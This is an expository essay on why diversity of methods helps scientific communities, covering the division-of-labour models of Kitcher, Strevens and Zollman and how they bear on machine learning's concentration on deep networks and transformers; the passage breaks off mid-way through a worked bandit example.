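# Diversity of methods in science, and what it implies for machine learning's reliance on one model family

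## What methodological diversity is, and why agreement can be a problem

Methodological diversity is variation in the methods, models or research programmes that members of a research community use on the same problem. Since the 1970s philosophers of science, and later modellers who simulate scientific communities, have argued that this variation can help a community learn, even when everyone in it can see which method looks best. The argument bears on machine learning, in which programs learn from examples, because most effort there has gone into deep neural networks and, since 2017, into one design for them, the transformer.

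In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned it for Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier's theory that burning bodies take up oxygen. To illustrate the puzzle behind the argument, Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence shifted at a single moment. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, it supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two numbers. Every chemist who follows the evidence accepts phlogiston that morning and switches to Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news arrives.

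None of these chemists has made a mistake, but a difference of two hundredths has led them all to choose the same theory. Nobody is left working on the runner-up, although one more experiment could reverse the order again. Kitcher argues that a ruler who wanted the truth about combustion would have preferred some of the chemists to be a little less clear-headed, so that both theories still had people working on them. Kitcher's equations for dividing researchers between methods give conditions under which individually sensible choices add up to a poor collective allocation.

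The decimals are invented, but the puzzle doesn't depend on them, since Kitcher gets the same result with ranges. He also gives two real cases. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still tried to revive phlogiston. Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out so long, but giving the old theory every last chance did chemistry no harm. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move continents as Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift required. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and geologists eventually accepted that continents move.

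Du Toit's case carries more weight than Priestley's because du Toit's side won. Priestley's stubbornness only gave scientists some extra assurance that the winning theory was right. Vindicated minorities are easy to find in hindsight, and two anecdotes are not enough to determine how many researchers a community should have working on ideas that look beaten.

### Kuhn and the use of differing standards

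Kitcher credits the historian of science Thomas Kuhn with raising the problem in his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn lists five things scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in producing new findings. Scientists share these standards, but the standards are imprecise and can conflict. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely attempted to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and competent chemists could disagree.

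Kuhn's sharper example is Copernicus's sun-centred system, which was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. It also conflicted with the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps. Its advantage was that it explained the broad pattern of planetary motion with one circle per planet, where Ptolemy needed two. Working astronomers had little reason to care about this kind of simplicity, because calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Kuhn observes that if nobody had valued it, nobody would have made the improvements that later made the system accurate.

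If all scientists chose between theories by one exact rule, they would all accept or all reject a new theory at once, even though new theories usually start out rough and little tested. Looser standards let some scientists try the new theory while others keep working on the old one, which spreads the risk of backing the wrong one. Kuhn had already made this argument in the 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. D'Agostino, in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012), counts it among Kuhn's most profound and most neglected arguments.

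Kuhn and Kitcher differ on how much reasonable disagreement does to keep a field diverse. Kuhn thinks scientists rarely all rush to the same theory at once, because reasonable people do not all read the evidence the same way. Kitcher takes no side on whether they do. He argues that a community can need to divide its work among theories even when everyone would be right to agree that one of them is inferior, and in that case the room Kuhn leaves for disagreement doesn't help. The difference matters for any field with a precise shared measure of success. Machine learning ranks much of its work by scores on shared benchmarks, which leave less room for the kind of disagreement Kuhn relied on.

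### Belief and pursuit

One way to resolve the puzzle is to separate believing a theory from working on it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction in 1977 (Fischer 2025, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). In what Laudan called the context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat as if it were true, for example when they decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the context of pursuit, they choose what to investigate, and they often choose something they find less credible than its rivals. Laudan needed the distinction to explain how new theories get started. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, a new one would never gain the support it needs.

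Laudan judged whether to accept a theory by how many problems it has solved and how important they are, and whether to pursue it by how quickly it is solving them. A young programme with few results may therefore deserve work if those results are coming quickly. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, interprets many scientific disputes as disputes about pursuit, in which the parties emphasise different questions, data or methods without necessarily disagreeing about what is true.

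Kitcher thinks it is too quick to conclude that all the chemists could believe Lavoisier while some of them worked on phlogiston. A lone inquirer who wants true beliefs has a poor reason to develop a doctrine that is probably false, since it will probably lead to more false beliefs. Working on the less likely theory begins to look rational only when the inquirer belongs to a group and cares what the group finds out. Laudan's test does not remove the difficulty either. If every chemist measures the rate of progress in the same way and pursues the theory with the highest rate, they all work on the same theory again. Fischer adds that the test gives little guidance on a concrete choice between new theories, because Laudan never explained how to quantify the rate or how to weigh one solved problem against another.

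The distinction is still necessary, because a community's beliefs are a poor guide to where its effort goes. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report. TechSpot reported that 76% of them thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass human cognition. Companies were spending billions on this approach at the time. These facts are compatible, because the people who answered were not always the people who spent the money, and larger models can be profitable without reaching general intelligence. But hedging depends on how work is distributed, and nearly everyone in a field can work on the same approach even when many of them doubt it.

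### What can differ within a community

Theories, methods, assumptions and persons can all vary, and they vary more independently than the word "diversity" suggests.

Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre of the universe, but they did much the same kind of calculation. In another of Kitcher's examples, two chemists who agree on all of chemistry look for the structure of a molecule by different methods, one using X-ray photographs and the other building models. Still, the two kinds of diversity often occur together. What Laudan called a research tradition, such as Darwinism or quantum theory, includes both assumptions about what exists in a domain and views about how to study it, so someone who changes tradition is likely to change methods as well.

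Assumptions are harder to count, since people seldom list them. A decision tree and a neural network are very different methods, but a researcher who trains both on the same hospital's records usually assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. Researchers can't discover that an assumption is false by adding a second method that also relies on it.

Different people use different methods only under certain conditions. Kitcher's chemists would all switch at noon even if they came from every country in Europe, because they share their evidence and their rule for judging it. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about research today in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, where they argue that ten thousand researchers who converge on one paradigm do not explore ten thousand directions. People who differ in training, ambition or loyalty,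 however, may well choose different methods.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have named the two kinds of sameness, and *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses their terms. A monoculture of knowers is a science whose members share a standpoint, and a monoculture of knowing is one whose members all do science in the same way, so a field could get rid of either one and still have the other.

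Five mechanisms might make diversity worth having:

- Hedging divides researchers between methods, so that the failure of the favourite does not leave the community with nothing.
- A community avoids premature agreement if some members keep testing an option that unlucky early results have made look bad.
- In a large space of possible approaches, researchers who start in different places or follow different rules of search can cover more ground.
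- Critics who do not share an assumption can expose it to colleagues who never noticed that they were making it.
- When several methods reach the same conclusion, each checks the others, provided that their errors have different sources.

These mechanisms need different kinds of diversity. Hedging needs people working on the alternative, regardless of what they believe or how similar they are. Avoiding premature agreement needs diversity only long enough for a fair test. Checking has the strictest requirements for methods, because two methods that fail on the same cases add little to each other, however different they look. Exposing an assumption may not need a second method, but it does need a critic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper all made some form of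 criticism between people central to knowledge. Diversity also has drawbacks. Muldoon's review of the models, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), treats differences in how scientists evaluate work as a burden as well as a benefit, particularly in interdisciplinary research.

### Model families and the levels of convergence

In machine learning, the closest thing to a method in Kitcher's sense is a model family, a group of systems that share a basic design. A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of questions, such as whether a patient is over sixty or has high blood pressure. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units determine the output. A deep network has many layers. Two companies'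 chatbots can belong to the same family even if they differ in size, data and training.

The transformer is a family of neural networks that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. From that list it computes three shorter ones for each token *i*: a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. An operation called attention then compares the query of each token with the keys of the others and turns the results into weights:

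*aᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ·kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ·kₘ*/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query list, and the weights for each token add up to 1. The token's new representation is the weighted sum Σⱼ *aᵢⱼvⱼ*. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", for example, "trophy" can have a large weight in the new representation of "it". A transformer stacks many such layers, and training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values. The operation is not specific to language, so the tokens can also be patches of an image or parts of a protein.

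How far machine learning has converged depends on the level at which methods are compared. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) describes successive steps of homogenization. With machine learning, many applications came to share a learning algorithm. With deep learning they came to share an architecture, and with large pretrained models they came to share the model itself. Counting transformers as a separate step gives four levels.

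| Level | What the systems share | What would be an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | The program infers how to do a task from examples | Rules that experts write by hand |
| Deep networks trained by gradient descent | Layers of units, with connection strengths that training adjusts in small steps to reduce error | Decision trees, support vector machines |
| Transformers | Attention between the parts of the input | Convolutional and recurrent networks, state-space models |
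| Large pretrained language models | One model, trained on a vast body of text, that developers adapt to many tasks | A separate model for each task; models that learn mainly from video or physical interaction |

The narrowest categories, transformers and general-purpose pretrained models, overlap, but neither contains the other. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) point out that AlphaFold is a transformer, yet its makers trained it only to predict protein structures. General-purpose pretrained models can also use other architectures.

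Any claim that machine learning has converged needs to specify a level, because the evidence differs between levels. At the level of deep networks, *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) describes a standard recipe: a deep model, backpropagation (the procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error), an optimiser from the gradient-descent family, and software tailored to neural networks. Convergence at this level is strong within computer science and weaker outside it. According to *From inference to prediction* (2026), medical researchers still rely heavily on logistic regression, a much older statistical method, although deep learning is growing faster in every broad field of science.

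The boundary between transformers and other networks has blurred. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space layer avoids this by carrying forward a running summary of fixed size. Many recent systems combine the two. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a long series of these hybrids, some of them converted from already trained transformers, and *HydraHead* (2026) cites two more from 2026, Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid. Whether hybrids count as departures from the transformer depends on whether "transformer" means a network with some attention or one that uses attention throughout. All of them are still deep networks, so they add no diversity at that broader level.

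Growth has been most visible in research on large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 5 papers on them in 2022 and 447 in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Some prominent researchers have meanwhile moved to "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun have both founded companies to develop them (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). World models are a real departure from language models, but they still learn from data, and LeCun's published designs are deep networks that often use transformers.

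Some evidence of narrowing can't be assigned to a particular level. Lu and colleagues measured how unequally the leading keywords were used in 7.2 million computer-science papers. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a single keyword dominates. The coefficient stayed flat from 1990 until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. The timing suggests a link to the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. But AI's share of computer-science papers also grew over those years, from 40% to more than 55%, so part of the rise may reflect researchers moving to different problems rather than using fewer methods on the same ones.

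## How to divide researchers between rival methods

In 1879 Charles Sanders Peirce wrote a note on the economy of research for the superintendent of the United States Coast Survey, who had to divide resources among scientists. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) traces the economic model that Kitcher used in 1990 back to that note. Most research communities have no one to assign researchers to methods, so Kitcher asks which division of researchers would give a community the best chance of solving a problem, and whether researchers who choose their own methods would come close to that division.

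### The best split

Kitcher imagines chemists who can look for a molecule's structure either with X-ray photographs or by building models. They all agree that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. But only model building could have revealed the structure, so they are still looking for it.

To find a better division, Kitcher gives each method a return function: the probability that the method solves the problem, as a function of the number of researchers working on it. One version is

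*pᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ*(1 − exp(−*kn*))

Here *n* is the number of researchers on method *i*, and *pᵢ* is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited labour. The constant *k* measures how quickly the chance of success approaches that ceiling as researchers join. Each researcher raises the chance by less than the one before. A method reaches half its ceiling with seven researchers if *k* = 0.1, but needs 139 if *k* = 0.005.

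Suppose that *n* of the community's *N* researchers use method 1 and the rest use method 2, and that the two methods can't both succeed. The community's chance of success is then the sum

*p*₁(1 − exp(−*kn*)) + *p*₂(1 − exp(−*k*(*N* − *n*)))

Moving another researcher to method 1 helps as long as method 1 gains more than method 2 loses. At the best split the gain equals the loss:

*kp*₁ exp(−*kn*) = *kp*₂ exp(−*k*(*N* − *n*))

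Cancelling *k*, taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

If this comes to *N* or more, everyone should use method 1. Splitting therefore helps only when ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*, or equivalently when *p*₁ exp(−*kN*) is less than *p*₂. Here *p*₁ exp(−*kN*) is the part of method 1's ceiling that remains unreached when everyone works on it. If that part is smaller than method 2's whole ceiling, some researchers should switch to method 2.

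With 100 researchers, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, the chance of success is 0.60 if everyone uses method 1. The hundredth researcher adds only about three millionths to that chance, and would add about ten thousand times as much by being the first to use method 2. Under the formula, the best split is about 53 researchers on method 1 and 47 on method 2, which raises the chance of success to 0.89. Method 2 should get nearly half the researchers even though it is only half as promising, because those researchers would add almost nothing to method 1's chance of success.

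With *k* = 0.005, the answer reverses. Now *kN* is 0.5, less than ln 0.6 − ln 0.3, or 0.69. Even all hundred people can't bring the better method to half its ceiling, so the community does best to assign everyone to that method.

| Researchers on method 1 and method 2 | Chance of success, *k* = 0.1 | Chance of success, *k* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.600 | 0.236 |
| 68 and 32 | 0.887 | 0.217 |
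| 53 and 47 | 0.894 | 0.203 |
| 0 and 100 | 0.300 | 0.118 |

So in this model, diversity helps only when a community is large relative to the number of researchers its methods can absorb. With these ceilings and the slower methods, splitting the community starts to help at about 140 researchers.

Kitcher extends the calculation to theories, including those in the phlogiston puzzle. Suppose the two theories have probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being true, here 0.51 and 0.49. If all the chemists work on the more probable theory, they gain *u*₁ when it is true and lose *u*₁ when it is false, so the expected value is (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁, or 0.02*u*₁. If they split, they gain a smaller amount *u*₂ when the true theory overcomes its problems, and nothing otherwise. A true theory with enough chemists working on it overcomes its problems with probability *p*, so the expected value of splitting is *pu*₂.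 At *p* = 0.5, splitting has the higher expected value whenever *u*₂ is more than 4% of *u*₁.

Much of this apparently overwhelming case comes from the assumption that backing a false theory is as bad as backing a true one is good. If wasted work counted as zero, putting everyone on the favourite would be worth 0.51*u*₁, and at *p* = 0.5 no split could match it. Kitcher notes that the values can be adjusted to the case. He also assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its difficulties, which he calls very optimistic. The result for methods depends on neither assumption, so it is more robust than the result for theories.

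### Researchers who want a prize

Chemists who each want to belong to the successful group will not produce the best split. If 99 colleagues use method 1, the last chemist has a 0.60 chance of success with them and a 0.03 chance alone on method 2, and so stays with method 1. Kitcher thinks that doing whatever most helps the community is a different ideal of rationality from the one philosophers usually have in mind, and real people meet it imperfectly.

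Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". Each wants the prize for discovering the structure, and if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Kitcher compares this to a lottery that may not pay out, where each new ticket-holder reduces the others' chances.

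In the example with *k* = 0.1, each of 100 chemists on method 1 has a 0.006 chance of the prize. A chemist who leaves for method 2 has a chance of 0.029, nearly five times as good. Others follow until nobody gains by moving. When both methods are close to their ceilings, that happens where *p*₁/*n* is about equal to *p*₂/(*N* − *n*), so

*n* ≈ *p*₁*N* / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

This gives 67 chemists on method 1. Counting them one at a time puts the exact equilibrium at 68 and 32, which gives the community a 0.887 chance of success, less than 0.01 below the maximum. Kitcher concludes that a thirst for fame can serve the community better than a pure concern for truth. When *k* is 0.005, the same selfish chemists all stay on method 1, which is the best allocation for the community.

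The egoists still put too many people on the favourite method, because each considers a method's average return per person, while the community's interest depends on how much one more person would add. Making the prize for success by method 2 about 1.8 times as large would lead them to the best split. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren found more generally, in a model of how people choose projects, that the choice is usually poor when credit is proportional to a project's importance and shared equally among those who succeed. Some ways of giving credit out of proportion to importance or contribution lead people to the best choice.

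Researchers who each want the prize for themselves also neglect long shots. If method 2's ceiling were lowered to 0.05, a lone defector would have a 0.0048 chance of the prize, less than the 0.006 from staying put, so nobody would leave method 1. The best split would be about 62 researchers on method 1 and 38 on method 2, which would raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.65. Kitcher's result requires the weaker method not to be too weak, so it may not apply to the approaches for which a community most needs volunteers.

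### Methods that need a critical mass

Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them. A few researchers may have no shared tools or instruments, and each newcomer then adds more than the one before. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped return function. If *m* is the number of researchers at which a method reaches its ceiling, then for *n* below *m*

*pᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ*(3(*n*/*m*)² − 2(*n*/*m*)³)

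and for larger *n* the chance stays at *pᵢ*. When *m* is less than half the community, both methods can reach their ceilings and the community should split. When *m* is between half and the whole, it may still pay to split, even at the cost of bringing neither method to its ceiling. When *m* is as large as the community or larger, everyone should use the better method.

In the earlier example of 100 researchers and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, if *m* is 30, any division with at least 30 people on each method gives a 0.90 chance of success. One such division, with 67 on method 1 and 33 on method 2, is also stable among prize-seekers. But if all 100 start on method 1, they stay there, because each has a 0.006 chance of the prize and a lone defector would have a chance of about 0.001. The community's chance of success then remains at 0.60, although everyone in it would recognise 0.90 as better.

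Several people have to switch methods together. In this example seven are too few, but if eight switched, each would have a 0.0066 chance of the prize, and others would then improve their chances by following until the community was split 67 to 33. Kitcher argues that a little local autocracy can make a community more flexible, because a laboratory head who switches can take a whole group of students along.

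Kitcher says that communities fall into the trap when they are too big. This depends on his assumption that *m* is a fixed share of the community. A community of ten with *m* = 3 avoids the trap, because a lone defector has a 0.078 chance of the prize, compared with 0.06 for staying. If *m* is a fixed number instead, size has the opposite effect. With *m* still at 30 and 1,000 researchers on method 1, each has a chance of only 0.0006, and a lone defector gains by leaving. Large communities are at risk when a serious attempt needs more researchers as the field grows, which may happen when a bigger field builds bigger instruments.

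### Credit for coming first

Science usually follows what sociologists call the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit and someone who makes it a month later gets little or none. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this rule as a way of allocating researchers. His argument assumes that the first discovery greatly benefits society and making it again adds nothing, which Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, calls the "winner-contributes-all" character of scientific races.

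The example with *k* = 0.1 assumes that only one method can succeed. If the methods instead succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is the sum of their chances minus the product. The best split of researchers then moves from 53 and 47 to about 56 and 44, because some of the work on method 2 would only repeat what method 1 had already found.

*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes Marge, the scheme that Strevens compares with the priority rule. Under Marge, scientists earn credit for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. That would produce the 53–47 split, because Marge doesn't account for duplication. Under the priority rule, scientists on the weaker project also face the risk that it succeeds but finishes after the stronger one. More people therefore join the stronger project, and the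 best split has shifted in the same direction. Some people stay on the weaker project because fewer scientists compete for the credit there.

The defence holds only where a second success adds little to the first. Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) gives the exception of two cures for the same disease, which may help partly different patients, so that having both is better than having only one.

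Independence also reduces the value of hedging, which depends on how often the second method can succeed where the first fails. The best split now gives a 0.72 chance of success, down from 0.89, and its gain over putting everyone on method 1 falls from 0.29 to 0.12. Kitcher says that his conclusions survive, with longer algebra, if both methods can succeed. That is true when the methods are independent, but it would not be if method 2 worked only in cases where method 1 also worked, because the community would then gain nothing from method 2 once method 1 was well staffed.

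### When success is hard to recognise

Kitcher's model assumes that everyone can tell whether a proposed answer is right. That may be nearly true for the structure of a molecule, but it isn't for many experimental findings. Romero points out that journals award priority after peer review, and reviewers check a paper's methods without repeating its experiments. In one large attempt to repeat published psychology studies, about 39% of the findings held up. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Papers whose findings could not be reproduced had roughly as many citations as those whose findings could.

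A winner can therefore take all the credit for a false result. Romero accepts that the reward system may spread researchers efficiently across new projects, but he objects that it gives them little reason to check one another's results. The model leaves out this problem because results in it never need checking. Competing to be first may also lower the quality of the research itself. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a simulation in which successful research habits spread through a population of scientists. Excessive rewards for coming first favoured "quick and dirty" studies.

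Credit also doesn't always go to whoever was first. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that individual scientists award prestige, rather than the community as a whole. Each scientist credits the person they believe came first, and learns about discoveries through people they know. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal, from work he had begun some twenty years earlier. In Rubin and Schneider's simple model, prestige accumulates with people who are already well connected. Researchers who expect this will choose projects partly by whether anyone will notice their success, which can keep them from dividing the labour in the best way.

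### Researchers who know less

Both Kitcher and Strevens assume that researchers know how many colleagues work on each project and what each project's return function is. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that researchers often know either, except perhaps in very small fields. They also question what the probabilities of success mean. Phlogiston chemistry had no chance of uncovering the real principles of combustion, however many people worked on it, so a figure such as 0.3 can only express what someone was willing to bet, and different people may bet differently.

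To see how much this matters, they simulated a community in which each scientist chose a project separately. They placed 500 scientists at random on a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges joined up. Distance on the grid represented how readily scientists communicated. The two projects had the same payoff and the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needed more people to reach that maximum. Under the Marge rule, each scientist calculated his or her contribution to each project and chose the one with the higher expected reward. When all the scientists could see each other, which took a radius of about 24 units, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results.

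Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced the radius within which each scientist could see colleagues. At 12 units or less, a majority worked on the easier project, a severe misallocation for a community of that size. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues on the easier project thinks it is short of people, so he or she overestimates how much one more person would help.

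Disagreement about the projects did less damage. In another set of runs, every scientist could again see all the others, but their opinions of how easy each project was differed slightly, though they were correct on average. About 1% of the scientists were on the wrong project when opinions varied least, and about 7% when they varied most. The higher figure rose to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. These errors put too many scientists on the easier project, although in a community of only 50, about 17% were wrongly on the harder one.

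Muldoon and Weisberg treat both results as evidence that the models are fragile, but the evidence from differences of opinion is weaker. Even at the largest spread, when the standard deviation of opinion about the harder project was as large as the true value, 93% of the scientists were in the right place, which looks more like robustness than fragility. The damage from poor information about colleagues is much harder to dismiss, since it can eliminate the minority project altogether. When the two defects occurred together, their effects added up at moderate radii but partly cancelled at small ones, because some scientists mistook the harder project for an easy one.

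Kitcher had anticipated part of this criticism. He replied that exact probabilities stand in for rough judgements that researchers do make, such as that a method has too many people on it. His own model partly supports this reply. The Marge rule, which Muldoon and Weisberg tested, requires scientists to know the actual number of people on each project. Kitcher's prize-seekers settle where *p*₁/*n* is about equal to *p*₂/(*N* − *n*), and when both methods are near their ceilings, they need to know only the proportion of researchers on each, which they could estimate from a fair sample of colleagues. Muldoon and Weisberg answer that samples aren't fair, because researchers mostly talk to people who work on similar things, and this objection applies to both versions.

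They still agree with Kitcher that communities are often right to hedge and that self-interest can help. They reject Strevens's stronger conclusion that the priority rule is the best incentive for real science. When scientists already crowd onto the favourite because they lack information, a rule that pushes them further towards it could leave no one working on the alternative. Strevens's 2013 paper investigates how the priority rule can produce "herding", in which far too many researchers join one programme, though it doesn't answer the simulations directly. According to Viola, the paper argues in part that a project may go for years without an objective measure of success, so its reputation depends on what other scientists think of it. Researchers then avoid unpopular projects for fear that their peers will undervalue the results and stop the funding too early.

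### Funders, training and new ideas

Researchers also don't choose freely among existing projects. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected in 1999 that Kitcher had overlooked funding agencies, which can pay for diversity if scientists propose different methods. Viola adds that agencies can just as well pay for concentration on one method. The European Commission made the Human Brain Project, an attempt to simulate the brain on computers from single neurons upwards, one of its two flagship research projects. In July 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider the funding allocation, partly because it neglected research that starts from the brain's functions and works down. The scientists' choice resembled the one Kitcher gave his chemists, between building a model and studying the thing itself, but the Commission had made much of that choice for them.

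Goldman also objects that skills may not transfer from one method to another. Kitcher's chemists switch without difficulty, whereas a crystallographer who takes up model building may need a few weeks to several months of preparation. Viola concludes that a community can set its division of labour more easily when it trains and hires people than by persuading them to change later. Relying on training and hiring also makes mistakes last longer, since professors who all use one method are likely to hire others who use it.

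The methods themselves have to come from somewhere. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) starts from the fact that the people who could create a new theory are the same people who develop the existing ones. In its simulation, the value of contributing to a theory is

(*A* + 1)^α / (*P* + 1)

where *A* is the number of scientists now working on the theory, *P* is the number of contributions they have made so far, and α measures how much they gain from working on the same thing. Company makes a theory more rewarding because people can specialise, while past contributions use up the easier questions. A theory that nobody has started has *A* = 0 and *P* = 0, so its value is always 1. If α is 2 and 100 scientists keep contributing to a single theory, it remains worth more than a new one for about 102 rounds. Scientists choose in proportion to these values, so a few leave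 earlier, and the community goes through cycles in which it concentrates on a theory and then moves on to others.

On this account, concentration on one theory is an ordinary phase of research that ends as the good questions the theory raises run out. But it ends only because the scientists can tell that further work on the theory is yielding less. Kitcher's chemists have even less to find out, since they know from the start how promising each method is. Muldoon and Weisberg proposed replacing such models with ones in which scientists make their choices as they learn from their own and their colleagues' results.

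## How shared evidence can lock a community into the wrong method

Most researchers learn how promising a method is only by using it or by reading the results of others who have. If unlucky early results make a good method look bad, people stop using it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. A community is locked in when it has stopped gathering evidence about an alternative and so cannot discover that the alternative is better. This can happen even if everyone reports the evidence honestly and interprets it correctly. In some models, sharing the evidence more widely makes lock-in more likely.

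### Stomach ulcers and the bacterial hypothesis

The philosopher Kevin Zollman introduced a model of this problem in 2010 with the history of peptic ulcer disease. From 1875 onwards, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed excess acid. Both ideas had some support, since several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in human and animal stomachs, and antacids relieved symptoms. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He found no bacteria living there and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination.

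Palmer used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but laboratories used silver mainly on nerve tissue. In Zollman's account, other scientists read Palmer's large, careful study, drew the reasonable conclusion and worked on acid instead. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren, who did use the silver stain, saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and recovered after taking antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

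The bacterial hypothesis probably didn't collapse in this way. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. The search covered one database and one language, so work on bacteria may have continued elsewhere, but the results suggest that the hypothesis already had little support before Palmer's study. Researchers had other reasons to lose interest in it. Nobody had managed to repeat two early experiments that linked ulcers to particular bacteria. Surgeons had a fairly effective operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially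 after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

Radomski and colleagues add that when more people read a flawed study, more people can notice the flaw. In 1940, two researchers warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. Surprising results usually start a controversy in a field, which keeps researchers working on both sides. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which a field dropped a better theory mainly because misleading results had spread too widely. Zollman's model therefore shows how lock-in could happen, but we lack a good historical example of it happening this way.

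### A model of researchers who learn from each other

Each researcher in the model is like a gambler facing two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. The gambler has to choose between exploring (playing an uncertain machine to learn about it) and exploiting (playing the machine that now looks best). In Zollman's version, the machines are methods and a payout is a successful use of one. Method A succeeds with probability 0.5 and method B with probability 0.499. In each round, each researcher picks one method and uses it 1,000 times, then sees their own results and those of any neighbours in a communication network.

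A researcher's belief about a method takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates that depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like counts of past successes and failures, so the researcher's estimate of the success rate is

α / (α + β)

After seeing *s* successes in *n* trials, the researcher adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β. Both parameters start as random numbers between 0 and 4, so the first 1,000 trials of a method far outweigh the researcher's initial opinion of it.

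Zollman assumes that researchers always use the method they currently estimate to be better and never try the other one just to learn about it. He gives several reasons, including that science rewards present success and that researchers who can read their colleagues' results have an incentive to leave the exploring to them.

Suppose that two researchers, Ada and Ben, see each other's results. Ada starts with α = 3 and β = 2 for method A and with α = 2 and β = 3 for method B. Her estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, so she uses A. Ben has the opposite beliefs and uses B. In the first round Ben gets 499 successes, exactly the average for B, but Ada is unlucky and gets only 480. A batch of 1,000 trials of method A turns out that badly or worse about 11% of the time. Ada's new estimates are

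- for method A, (3 + 480) / (5 + 1,000) = 0.481
- for method B, (2 + 499) / (5 + 1,000) = 0.499

Ben's estimates are almost the same, so both researchers use B in the next round. Neither is now testing A, so their estimates of it stay at about 0.48. Their estimates of B settle near its true rate of 0.499, so they will probably never return to A.

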